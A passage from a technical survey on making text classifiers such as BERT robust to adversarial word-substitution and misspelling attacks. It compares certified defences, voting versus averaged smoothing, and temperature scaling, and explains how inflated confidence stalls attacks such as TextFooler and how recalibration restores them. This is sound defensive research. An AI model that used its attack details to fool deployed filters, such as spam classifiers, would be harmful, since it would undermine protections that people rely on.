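Training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of those swaps by 27 percentage points, and of simple edits by almost 20. It cut the success rate of swaps from a masked language model, the attack here most similar to BERT-Attack, by barely two points. The attacker also needed more edits to succeed (an average of 76 for masked-model swaps, up from 49), so success rates understate the benefit somewhat. Against the models that rerank search results, inserted sentences succeeded 21.1% of the time without a defence, 21.8% after training on gradient-guided swaps and 23.0% after training on simple edits. Only training on insertions helped much, reducing the rate to 0.2%.

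*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found a similar boundary with a BERT spam filter. Training on inserted characters also protected the filter against deleted and swapped characters, but the protection was much weaker and less even against look-alike letters from other alphabets and tricks with the order in which characters appear on screen.

PGD transferred poorly in Tamber and colleagues' experiments, but this may not conflict with the success of FreeLB++. They used a single PGD step with a bound on the perturbation, and PGD with a small bound was also weak in Li and colleagues' tests. Nobody in these studies ran a long, unbounded embedding search against inserted text, so it is unclear whether FreeLB++ would protect a model from attacks other than word substitution and misspelling.

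## Certified defences and the cost of voting over many copies

Certified defences, which come with a proof that no permitted change to a text can alter the answer, mostly use one of two methods. Interval bound propagation calculates how much the model's output could change, while randomised smoothing takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text. SAFER and RanMASK, the benchmark's two certified defences, both use smoothing, and their scores depend heavily on how the classifier combines its outputs for the copies.

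### Carrying an interval through a network

If an attacker may replace any of the words in a text with near-synonyms, there are too many possible versions to test. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, reported a median of $10^{31}$ versions per IMDB review. They instead calculated a range that must contain the model's output for every version. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) published a similar method at about the same time in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

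Jia and colleagues start from the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and all its permitted replacements. In the earlier made-up example, "foolish" lies at (0, 0), "silly" at (1, 0) and "daft" at (0, 1), so the box runs from 0 to 1 in both dimensions. If the inputs of a linear unit $z=a^\top x+b$ lie between $\ell$ and $u$, its output lies in the interval

$$[\mu-r,\ \mu+r],\qquad \mu=\tfrac12 a^\top(\ell+u)+b,\qquad r=\tfrac12|a|^\top(u-\ell)$$

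For a unit that computes $2x_1-3x_2+1$, the centre $\mu$ is 0.5 and the radius $r$ is 2.5, so the output lies between −2 and 3. The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends gives the new interval, [0, 3]. A second unit that computes $2x_1-x_2+1$ also has the interval [0, 3].

Suppose the last layer subtracts the second unit from the first and adds 1, and the classifier answers "negative review" if the result is above zero. The calculated lower bound is then 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and the upper bound is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4. Part of that interval is below zero, so there is no certificate. The real result is 1 for all three words, because the two units always have the same value after the ReLU, but the calculation treats them as if they could vary independently.

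Interval bounds work poorly on deep networks because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide and usually widens them further. If every layer doubled the excess, the twelve layers of the standard BERT model would multiply it by about 4,000. Attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different words, also loosens the bounds, because the upper bound on one word's weight assumes the highest possible score for that word and the lowest possible scores for all the others. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable result. Jia and colleagues used small, shallow networks, as did Huang and colleagues.

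Training can make the intervals narrower. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss $L$ and the upper bound $\bar L$ that the intervals give for the loss on any permitted version:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)}\big[(1-\kappa)\,L+\kappa\,\bar L\,\big]$$

They began with small boxes and gradually enlarged them. They also let training adjust the word vectors so that synonyms fitted into tighter boxes. Without that adjustment, no convolutional network (CNN) they trained could be certified on more than 52.2% of the development texts, compared with over 70% with it.

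Giving all synonyms the same vector would be simpler and would make substitutions harmless, but Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms linked 19,122 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Interval training against augmentation and adversarial training

Jia and colleagues compared their method with data augmentation on 1,000 IMDB reviews. They left out adversarial training because searching for an attack at every training step would have been too slow. Their augmentation added four randomly altered copies of each training text, whereas the benchmark's version added texts that had fooled a model.

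They measured each model in two ways. The first is accuracy under attack by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines promising substitutions. This is an upper estimate of robustness, since a better search might find more errors. The second is certified accuracy, the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. This is a lower bound, since the intervals may be too wide to prove robustness that exists. The table also includes SNLI, where the model judges whether the second of two short sentences follows from the first, and the attacker may change only the second.

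| Model and training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN, ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| IMDB, CNN, augmentation | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| IMDB, CNN, interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words, augmentation | 7.7% | 68.5% |
| SNLI, bag of words, interval bounds | 72.7% | 75.0% |

The robustness of the interval-trained CNN to these substitutions is therefore known to within a percentage point. The augmented CNN's robustness could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. The certified figure of 0.3% is weak evidence against augmentation, because the augmented CNN's training did nothing to keep the intervals narrow. Interval training reduced clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, augmentation did almost as well as interval training under attack, probably because substitutions produce far fewer versions of a short sentence.

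Huang and colleagues did include adversarial training. They used HotFlip, an attack that chooses replacements using gradients, for both training and testing. They allowed up to three synonym swaps or keyboard typos in short film-review sentences from the SST dataset, and up to two typos in AG News texts. These limits were low enough that they could check every permitted version, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence.

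| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | Under HotFlip | Every version checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | Interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, typos | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
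| | Interval bounds | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Against typos in SST, adversarial training looks slightly better than interval training under HotFlip, but about two-thirds of its apparent successes fail the full check. Changing one letter, from "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", reversed a prediction that HotFlip had failed to change. With synonyms, where no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, adversarial training is within two points of interval training in the full check and has higher clean accuracy. Its weakness against typos in this experiment seems to come from an inner attack that explored too little of a large space.

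### How a vote becomes a proof

Randomised smoothing needs only the labels a model outputs, so it works with BERT or any other network. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes copies of a text, replacing each word with a random choice from up to 100 related words. A base classifier trained on texts altered in the same way labels each copy, and the label with the most votes is the answer.

If an attacker changes "foolish" to "silly", the random choices at that position come from the words related to "silly" instead. The two lists overlap, so many copies could have arisen from either text. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap, as a share of the list, between word $i$ and any of its synonyms. Changing all $n$ words can then shift any label's share of the vote by at most $1-\prod_i q_i$. In the worst case the winner loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the answer is safe if

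$$p_A-p_B>2\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i\Big)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up on the text as received. As a made-up example, let five words have synonyms, each with an overlap of 98%. The product is 0.904, so a share can shift by at most 9.6 percentage points. A vote of 80% to 20% has a margin of 60 points, well above the required 19.2, and the text is certified. With thirty such words the required margin would be 91 points, and the same vote would prove nothing.

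The exact vote shares are unknown because there are too many possible copies to classify. Ye and colleagues estimate them from 5,000 random copies and add an allowance for sampling error. For two labels and 99% confidence, this allowance raises the required margin by 4.6 percentage points. With 16 copies it would raise it by 81 points, so a sample large enough for a prediction may be nearly useless for a certificate.

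On 1,250 IMDB reviews, SAFER certified 81.16% with a CNN, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method and 78.74% for Huang and colleagues'. Those gaps are small for a sample of that size. Replacing the CNN with BERT made a larger difference, raising SAFER's figure to 87.35%. Ye and colleagues did not compare SAFER with augmentation or adversarial training.

The number of related words has to be a compromise. With 20 per word, the CNN had 88.47% clean accuracy but only 65.58% certified accuracy, because the lists overlapped too little. With 1,000, the copies differed so much from the original text that clean accuracy fell to 67.54%.

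### Masking words instead of replacing them

SAFER's proof covers only the synonyms in its own table. RanMASK, from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, needs no table. It replaces random words in each copy with the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during pretraining. If the attacker has altered only a few words, most copies contain few or none of the altered words. RanMASK's proof therefore covers misspellings as well as synonyms.

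Let the text have $h$ words, of which $k$ remain visible in each copy, and let the attacker alter at most $d$. The text is certified if the winning label's share $p$ satisfies

$$p-\beta\Delta>\tfrac12,\qquad \Delta=1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the probability that at least one altered position is visible. The factor $\beta$ is the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a copy of the original text in which at least one of those positions is visible. If 90% of a 40-word text is masked, four words are visible, and with five altered words $\Delta$ is 42.7%. Setting $\beta$ to 1, which is always safe, requires a vote share above 92.7%. Zeng and colleagues instead set $\beta$ equal to $p$, which lowers the requirement to 87.3%. They justified this by measuring $\beta$ at randomly chosen positions, but an attacker chooses positions deliberately,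 so the certificates are approximate and may somewhat overstate robustness.

On AG News with 90% masking, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts against any change to five words, with 91.1% clean accuracy. With 40% masking, clean accuracy was 96.2%, but the corresponding certificate covered one word. Sentiment is harder because it may depend on a single word such as "love", which heavy masking usually hides. On a version of SST, the best certificate covered two words, and clean accuracy fell by about ten points.

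### Why one column cannot hold both kinds of figure

Ye and colleagues wrote that SAFER's accuracy under attack on IMDB must be at least its certified accuracy of 87.35%. In the benchmark, its accuracy under TextFooler was 39.5%. The proof may still be correct, because it assumes that the attacker uses SAFER's synonym table, and the benchmark gave the attacker a different one. The benchmark also averaged the copies' outputs, whereas the proof applies to voting.

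Interval bounds show a similar mismatch. Dong and colleagues list 69.5% accuracy under PWWS for an interval-trained CNN on IMDB, below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues had certified. An attack cannot lower accuracy below a validly certified figure if the model, test texts and permitted replacements are all the same, so at least one of them must have differed.

Even certified figures are hard to compare with each other. Jia and colleagues' method certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews in their own paper and 79.74% in Ye and colleagues' test, which used a different synonym table. *Causal Intervention* presents 76.45% as the best certified result on IMDB, although Ye and colleagues had reported 87.35% two years earlier. This is most likely because the two papers permitted different changes.

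A table that mixes certified accuracy with accuracy under a particular attack can also reverse a ranking. In Huang and colleagues' typo test, interval training had a guaranteed accuracy of 73.1%, and adversarial training scored 74.9% under HotFlip. Side by side, these figures would make adversarial training seem better, although its real robustness was 25.8%. A table should report the two measures in separate columns and state which changes the certified figures cover.

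### Averaging outputs or counting votes

A smoothed classifier can combine its copies in two ways. It can count one vote per copy, or it can average the raw scores that the base classifier gives each label. Li and colleagues used averages in their main results, but they also tried voting on AG News:

| Accuracy under TextFooler | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5% | 68.6% |
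| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9% | 47.9% |

SAFER is far behind FreeLB++ (51.5%) with averaging but 27 points ahead with voting, although the base classifier is no better at classifying attacked text.

Reporting votes instead of averaged scores can hide an attacker's progress. At each word it attacks, TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most. Suppose a swap reduces the averaged score from 0.97 to 0.93. The attacker keeps the swap and builds on it. If the classifier reports votes and all 100 copies still choose the correct label, the score is 1.00 before and after the swap. The attacker sees no progress and gives up on that word, even if two or three such swaps together would have changed the answer.

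Zeng and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the benchmark, measured how closely the copies' votes agreed when TextFooler began its search. The average entropy, which is zero when all copies agree, was 0.006 for SAFER, 0.025 for RanMASK with 5% masking and 0.587 for RanMASK with 90% masking. The methods with near-unanimous votes also gained most from voting. RanMASK with 5% masking is an extreme case because its certificate covers almost no altered words.

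The difference of almost 47 points for SAFER may not be due to voting alone. The voting row gives an attack success rate of 17.6%, which fits the clean accuracy of 95.4% in Zeng and colleagues' RanMASK experiments but not the 94.3% printed beside it. Li and colleagues therefore probably took the row from those experiments, in which SAFER used the attacker's own synonym table. But averaging did poorly there too: SAFER scored 26.1% with averaging and 78.6% with voting against TextFooler, and 29.0% and 63.4% against BERT-Attack.

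Voting also affects how RanMASK compares with augmentation and adversarial training. Zeng and colleagues tested all of them on AG News with RoBERTa. DeepWordBug, the third attack, misspells words.

| Accuracy under attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| PGD | 22.3% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| FreeLB | 24.6% | 28.3% | 44.0% |
| Augmentation | 23.7% | 39.1% | 49.7% |
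| RanMASK, averaging | 42.7% | 30.0% | 45.4% |
| RanMASK, voting | 55.1% | 41.1% | 57.5% |

RanMASK leads in every column if it votes. If it averages, augmentation beats it under two of the three attacks.

Both groups recommend averaging when the aim is to show that a defence works, since there was no effective attack on voting classifiers. An adaptive attack would be better evidence than either figure. Zeng and colleagues expect SAFER to be considerably less robust against an attack that changes several words at once, because such an attack could make progress where single swaps have no visible effect.

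Randomness can also obstruct an attacker's search. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) varied the number of randomly masked copies used for each prediction. The model generally did best with a single copy and became more vulnerable with more, and the paper concludes that the model's robustness came largely from obscuring the attack. A plausible reason for the added vulnerability is that extra copies average out the noise that misleads the attacker.

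That result casts doubt on some defences that need very little computation. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) describes a defence that replaces random words with synonyms once per input, without voting or a certificate. With this defence, an LSTM on IMDB kept 82.2% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 26.3% without a defence and 29.3% after training on additional attacked texts. The defence needs only one forward pass, but the three attacks tested were standard searches not designed for a model whose outputs vary randomly.

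There is still a reasonable case for using voting in practice. Zeng and colleagues expect it to improve the protection of deployed systems considerably, and a real attacker may see only a label, such as whether a spam filter let a message through. But the operator of an undefended classifier can also hide its scores, without any extra computation. Evaluations should therefore compare a voting defence with an undefended model that returns only labels, and test both with an attack that needs only labels.

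### What the copies cost

Li and colleagues used 100 copies of each text on AG News and 16 on IMDB, so classifying a text takes 100 times the usual computation on AG News and 16 times on IMDB. At average text lengths, the model processes about 4,400 words to classify one news text and 3,300 to classify one film review. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

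Attacks require more computation by the same factor. TextFooler needed 350 queries per text against SAFER on AG News, which amount to 35,000 forward passes, compared with 317 for undefended BERT. On IMDB, the number rises from 488 passes to about 27,000. This may explain why Li and colleagues used fewer copies for the longer texts, although they give no reason.

By the earlier estimate, three epochs of FreeLB++ on AG News take as much compute as 30 million forward passes, about 29 million more than ordinary fine-tuning. Smoothing with 100 copies adds 99 passes per text classified, so it matches that extra compute after roughly 300,000 texts. The same calculation for IMDB, with ten training steps and 16 copies, gives about 135,000 reviews.

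Certifying a label takes many more copies than predicting one. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to certify it, but only 100 in their attack tests. Interval bounds instead add computation mainly during training. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a training epoch took two to four times as long as usual, but an ordinary prediction then needs no extra computation and a certificate needs about two forward passes. They certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

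### Newer certified methods

Recent work mostly extends smoothing. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random words instead of masking them, and its proof covers edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. It had higher clean accuracy than RanMASK and certified a larger set of altered texts on four of five datasets. Results on AG News were mixed. RanMASK did better there at masking rates above 90%, probably because a mask preserves the position of a missing word, which matters more in short texts. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the deletion rate instead of fixing it in advance.

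*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results, where an attacker alters a document to move it up the list. *CluCERT* (2025) extends certification to large language models by masking random words and filling the gaps with words of similar meaning. SmoothLLM, a defence for chat models, also combines the results from many altered copies of a prompt. For large language models, each additional copy requires another run of a network far larger than BERT.

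## Label smoothing, flooding and temperature scaling as cheap alternatives

Adversarial training adds compute to every training step, and voting over many copies adds it each time the model is used. Some defences avoid both by changing only the loss function. Wang and Lin compared several of these with PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, the embedding-space methods described earlier. Temperature scaling beat those methods by more than 30 percentage points on some datasets, but most of that lead probably comes from how Wang and Lin ran the attacks.

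### Changing only the loss

Flooding keeps the training loss from falling to zero. The developer chooses a flood level $b$ and replaces the loss $J$ with

$$\tilde J=|J-b|+b$$

When the training loss is above the flood level $b$, flooding changes nothing. Below $b$, the gradient reverses, so the next update raises the loss. With $b=0.1$, for example, a loss of 0.04 counts as 0.16, and the training loss ends up hovering around 0.1. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) used flooding as a defence, on the theory that it leads training to weights around which the loss varies smoothly. A single flood level treats all texts as equally difficult. *AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) set a separate level for each training example, but was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary data.

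Label smoothing changes the target instead. With $K$ labels and a coefficient $\alpha$, the target probability of label $c$ for a text whose correct label is $y$ becomes

$$q_c=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf 1[c=y]+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With two labels and $\alpha=0.2$, the target is 90% for the correct label and 10% for the other. The loss is then lowest when the logits (the raw scores the model converts into probabilities) differ by $\ln 9\approx 2.2$. With an ordinary target of 100%, the loss keeps falling however large this difference gets.

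Adversarial label smoothing uses the worst possible smoothed label for each example, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, describe it. The loss is highest when the whole share $\alpha$ goes to the label that the model considers least likely:

$$q_c=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf 1[c=y]+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[c=k],\qquad k=\arg\min_j p_j$$

Finding that label takes no search. If there are two labels and the model is right, $k$ is the wrong label, so $\alpha=0.1$ gives the correct label the same 90% target as standard smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$. Four of the six datasets in the benchmark have two labels, so the two kinds of smoothing should behave similarly on them.

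Temperature scaling divides every logit $l_c$ by a temperature $T$:

$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i\exp(l_i/T)}$$

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) proposed training at a high temperature as a defence. At $T=10$, 90% confidence requires a logit gap of 22, compared with 2.2 at $T=1$. Training therefore pushes the logits further apart, and an attacker should have to shift them further to change the answer. This helps only if the effect of a word swap on the logits doesn't grow in the same proportion. The logits are divided by $T$ only during training, so afterwards a gap of 22 gives 99.99999997% confidence.

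Wang and Lin trained at $T=10$ and added a variant of their own, in which the temperature depends on the entropy $H(p)$ of the prediction:

$$T=T_{\text{base}}+\alpha H(p),\qquad T_{\text{base}}=10,\quad \alpha=0.5$$

The paper says in one place that uncertain predictions should get a lower temperature and in another that they should get a higher one. Its formula gives them a slightly higher one. With two labels, the entropy cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35.

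None of these methods needs an extra pass. With five inner steps, PGD needs six backward passes per example, and FreeLB and TAVAT need about five. Training RoBERTa with PGD took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the dataset. FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long, and TAVAT took 2.6 to 4.2 times as long. The methods that change only the loss took 1.0 to 1.3 times as long. The figures for adversarial training are rough. On MRPC, PGD took 10.2 times as long with RoBERTa, but Wang and colleagues measured 3.3 times with BERT, a model of similar size, on the same type of GPU.

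### Results on six datasets

SST-2 and MR contain sentences from film reviews. MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same, and SciTail whether one follows from another. The other two datasets, SIQA and CSQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Wang and Lin attacked each model with TextFooler and TextBugger on the default settings of the TextAttack library, without the limits that Li and colleagues had imposed. This table gives accuracy under TextFooler for BERT, in per cent:

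| BERT | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.59 | 3.94 | 2.32 | 44.45 |
| PGD | 8.73 | 12.85 | 9.86 | 50.19 |
| FreeLB | 8.57 | 6.66 | 11.48 | 47.04 |
| TAVAT | 10.71 | 8.26 | 8.70 | 52.21 |
| Flooding-X | 11.64 | 5.44 | 7.48 | 49.62 |
| Label smoothing | 12.25 | 13.60 | 6.32 | 48.02 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.54 | 11.07 | 5.97 | 50.80 |
| Temperature scaling | 41.63 | 35.27 | 41.62 | 52.02 |
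| Temperature scaling with entropy | 43.27 | 38.09 | 42.49 | 54.47 |

Clean accuracy on SST-2 stays between 89.8% and 92.6% for all nine models. The other encoders' SST-2 results, again under TextFooler, look similar at the top of the ranking but less similar lower down. BGE-M3 is a newer model designed to produce text embeddings.

| SST-2 | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.80 | 8.57 | 6.59 |
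| PGD | 8.79 | 8.73 | 6.59 |
| FreeLB | 6.43 | 10.32 | 6.43 |
| TAVAT | 9.23 | 11.04 | 6.70 |
| Flooding-X | 5.44 | 7.36 | 4.50 |
| Label smoothing | 11.64 | 22.24 | 12.74 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 23.50 | 15.76 | 12.96 |
| Temperature scaling | 45.63 | 55.02 | 45.96 |
| Temperature scaling with entropy | 48.93 | 56.07 | 47.61 |

Label smoothing usually beats adversarial training, but on MRPC with BERT, all three adversarial methods beat both kinds of smoothing. With RoBERTa on the same dataset, adversarial label smoothing beats all three adversarial methods (10.6%), and PGD does worse than the undefended model (5.3% against 6.1%). On MR, PGD raises BERT's accuracy by 8.9 points but lowers DeBERTa's by 4.6. Temperature scaling loses its large lead on SciTail, where TAVAT slightly beats plain temperature scaling with BERT.

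Wang and Lin conclude that Flooding-X consistently does worse than the other methods. Most of their results support this, but with BERT on SST-2, Flooding-X beats all three adversarial methods under TextFooler. Wang and colleagues, whose lead author also led the benchmark, later repeated that test and got 4.1% for Flooding-X and 12.6% for PGD, reversing the order. A gap of a few points in these tables is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. Flooding-X also did worse than single-step adversarial training in Yang and colleagues' tests.

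The defences differ little on the two common-sense datasets. With RoBERTa on SIQA, all nine models score between 58% and 63% under attack, including the undefended one at 58.0%. In the later paper, undefended BERT scores only 3.7% on SIQA. The change of encoder is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the attack in the benchmark was probably much weaker.

The entropy-based variant beats plain temperature scaling by 0.2 to 4.1 points in all 24 comparisons in the first table, which cover four datasets, three encoders and two attacks. This is surprising because the variant changes the temperature by at most 3.5%, and when Raina and colleagues doubled the temperature from 10 to 20, accuracy under TextFooler stayed at about 23%. Wang and Lin report a single figure for each combination and don't show how much results vary across repeated training runs, so it is hard to say where the gain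 comes from.

### Default settings against a search

Wang and Lin ran PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT with the default settings of TextDefender, the library from Li and colleagues' benchmark. For both kinds of label smoothing, they tried five coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5. They chose the learning rate by clean accuracy on validation data but do not say how they chose the coefficient. If they used accuracy under attack, smoothing had a further advantage.

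The defaults are five steps of length 0.03, a random start of size 0.05 and a bound of 1. The perturbation can therefore grow to at most $0.05+5\times0.03=0.2$, so it never reaches the bound. This is effectively the unbounded search that Li and colleagues recommended, but with five steps instead of their ten or 30. In their AG News experiments, the extra steps probably added about six points. A gain of that size would bring adversarial training level with label smoothing on several of these datasets, but leave it far behind temperature scaling.

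The search also affects the compute comparison. Wang and Lin tried three learning rates for every method. If they tried every rate with every coefficient, label smoothing took 15 training runs with one backward pass per example. PGD took three runs with six passes each, for a total of 18 passes per example, and FreeLB took about 15 passes in total. Label smoothing needs much less compute for someone who already knows a good coefficient, but in this experiment it may have used as much as adversarial training.

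Using the extra compute for longer ordinary training would not have helped much. Raina and colleagues doubled the number of epochs for an undefended DeBERTa, and its accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 18.8%.

### How extreme confidence stalls an attack

A model whose confidence stays very close to 100% hides an attacker's progress, as near-unanimous votes do. For example, two classifiers might differ only in that the second's logits are always 20 times the first's, so both give the same answer to every text. An attacker has two possible word swaps, and neither changes the answer on its own.

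| Text | Logits, model A | Confidence in correct label | Logits, model B | Confidence in correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | 88.1% | (40, 0) | 100% |
| First swap only | (1, 0) | 73.1% | (20, 0) | 100% |
| Second swap only | (0.9, 0) | 71.1% | (18, 0) | 100% |
| Both swaps | (−0.1, 0) | 47.5% | (−2, 0) | 11.9% |

Against model A, the attacker notices that each swap helps, combines them and succeeds. Against model B, the first three confidences all round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the attacker has no reason to keep either swap. Model B would score higher in a benchmark even though the same altered text fools both models.

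Raina and colleagues call this an illusion of robustness and produced it in a DeBERTa classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes, the same film-review data as MR. They divided the classifier's logits by a very small temperature, which raised its confidence without changing any predictions. Accuracy under TextFooler still rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. TextFooler begins by ranking the words of a text by importance, and the rankings for the original and rescaled models had an average correlation of only 0.29.

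Developers can cause the same effect by accident. Some training code rescales the gradient to a fixed length before every weight update. When Raina and colleagues added this step to PGD training, the model's average confidence on clean texts rose from 97.6% to 99.96%, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 19.9% to 58.0%. Researchers who reported only the 58.0% accuracy would appear to have greatly improved adversarial training.

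### Recalibrating before the attack

An attacker with access to the logits can undo the effect by choosing a new temperature. The simplest method picks the temperature that makes the correct labels $c_i^*$ of a set of clean validation texts $x_i$ most probable:

$$T_a=\arg\min_T\sum_i-\log P(c_i^*\mid x_i;T)$$

The attacker divides the logits by $T_a$, runs the usual attack on this recalibrated copy and tries the resulting texts on the original model. Dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which logit is largest, so a text that fools the copy also fools the original. In the example, $T_a=20$ would turn model B back into model A.

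| DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy under TextFooler | Usual attack | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Same model with inflated confidence | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD with rescaled gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| Training at $T=200$ with rescaled gradients | 56.6% | 26.8% |

Standard PGD loses none of its small gain, so that gain is real. Training at a high temperature appears to gain 38 points over the comparable model trained at $T=1$, but keeps only about eight of them.

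Extremely low confidence can also disrupt an attack, although the effect under TextFooler was only about three points. Recalibrating on clean texts did not remove this effect. Raina and colleagues instead searched for the temperature at which an attack on validation texts did the most damage, which worked but took much longer. They also tried attacking an ordinary model and reusing the altered texts, but this is a poor substitute for recalibration because it reduced the accuracy of one overconfident model only from 56.5% to 52.5%.

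Wang and Lin mention no recalibration. They took temperature scaling from Raina and colleagues' paper and credit it with counteracting the illusion of robustness, but they attacked the models on default settings, which is how the illusion arises. Both papers report results for $T=10$ on the same film reviews:

| Accuracy under TextFooler | Wang and Lin, undefended | Wang and Lin, $T=10$ | Raina and colleagues, $T=1$, recalibrated | Raina and colleagues, $T=10$, recalibrated |
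|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9% | 35.3% | 21.0% | 25.9% |
| RoBERTa | 6.8% | 42.4% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| DeBERTa | 9.9% | 47.8% | 18.8% | 23.2% |

The gain is 31 to 38 points without recalibration and four to five points with it. The set-ups clearly differed in other ways too, since the undefended models' scores are far apart. But those models did worse in the 2025 benchmark, so its attacks were probably no weaker in general. The scores at $T=10$ are most likely high because the search stalled.

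Temperature scaling may still be the better choice. With DeBERTa on these reviews, it scored 3.3 points higher than PGD after recalibration and needed no extra passes. The same lead was 42 points in the 2025 benchmark. The 3.3-point lead is also uncertain, because temperature scaling's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three training runs. On AG News, training on the full dataset at $T=20$ lowered recalibrated accuracy from 29.5% to 23.5%.

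Label smoothing is less likely to produce an illusion of robustness, since with two labels the coefficients in the search give target confidences between 75% and 95%. Adversarial label smoothing is riskier because, with two labels and a coefficient of 0.5, the target for a correctly classified text is 50%, which would make the model extremely underconfident. Neither paper checked for this illusion by recalibrating a label-smoothed model.

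The uncorrected scores also make later comparisons harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues propose a defence that removes the dominant direction from the vectors representing each text. They report 30.4% for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler, the best result in their table, but they leave out temperature scaling, which scored 41.6% in the earlier benchmark. Recalibrating both models before the attack would show which is more robust.

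### Whole test sets and the missing generative models

Wang and Lin attacked every text in each test set because a small sample may not represent a model's performance. This prevents researchers from picking a favourable sample, but it adds little precision here. SST-2 has 1,821 test texts and MR has 1,066, compared with the 1,000 per dataset that Li and colleagues sampled. For a score near 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.4 points with 1,821 texts and ±1.9 with 1,000. The score for PGD on SST-2 differed by 3.9 points between the benchmark and the later paper, so repeating the training several times would have been a better use of the compute.

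The benchmark leaves out generative language models partly because Wang and Lin found that Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, prompted without fine-tuning, were less accurate than the encoders on clean text. Llama 3 scored at most 90.1% on SST-2, compared with 91.5% for BERT. They also cite the resources needed to run large models, the influence of prompt wording on results, and earlier research's focus on encoders.

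The argument from accuracy was already weak when they made it. Their table includes figures from another study in which GPT-3.5 scored up to 98% on SST-2, above every encoder, although it did worse on MRPC. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are also now far behind current models. The comparison puts generative models at a disadvantage too, because they were prompted while the encoders were fine-tuned. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model, it reached 93.5% on SST-2, compared with 92.1% for BERT. Under TextFooler its accuracy fell to 5.7%, so it needed a defence just as much.

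Compute is a better reason, but how much an attack needs depends on the size of the model. TextFooler used about 90 queries per text against undefended BERT on SST-2, or roughly 150,000 for the whole test set. That is manageable for a small open model but takes a lot of compute for a large one. The effect of prompt wording is also a difficulty, but researchers can use the same prompt for all defences or fine-tune the model to output a label, as with Qwen.

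## Comparing methods at equal training time

Wang and Lin gave each adversarial training method its default number of inner steps and reported the extra training time separately. Another option is to fix the training time and let each method use it differently. Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, did this with FAT, an adversarial training method that takes one inner step per example and spends the time it saves on more epochs. On IMDB, BERT trained with FAT kept 70.8% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 26.3% for PGD. Much of that lead comes from how long each method trained, and some may come from scores that Yang and colleagues copied from an earlier paper.

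### One gradient step from a remembered start

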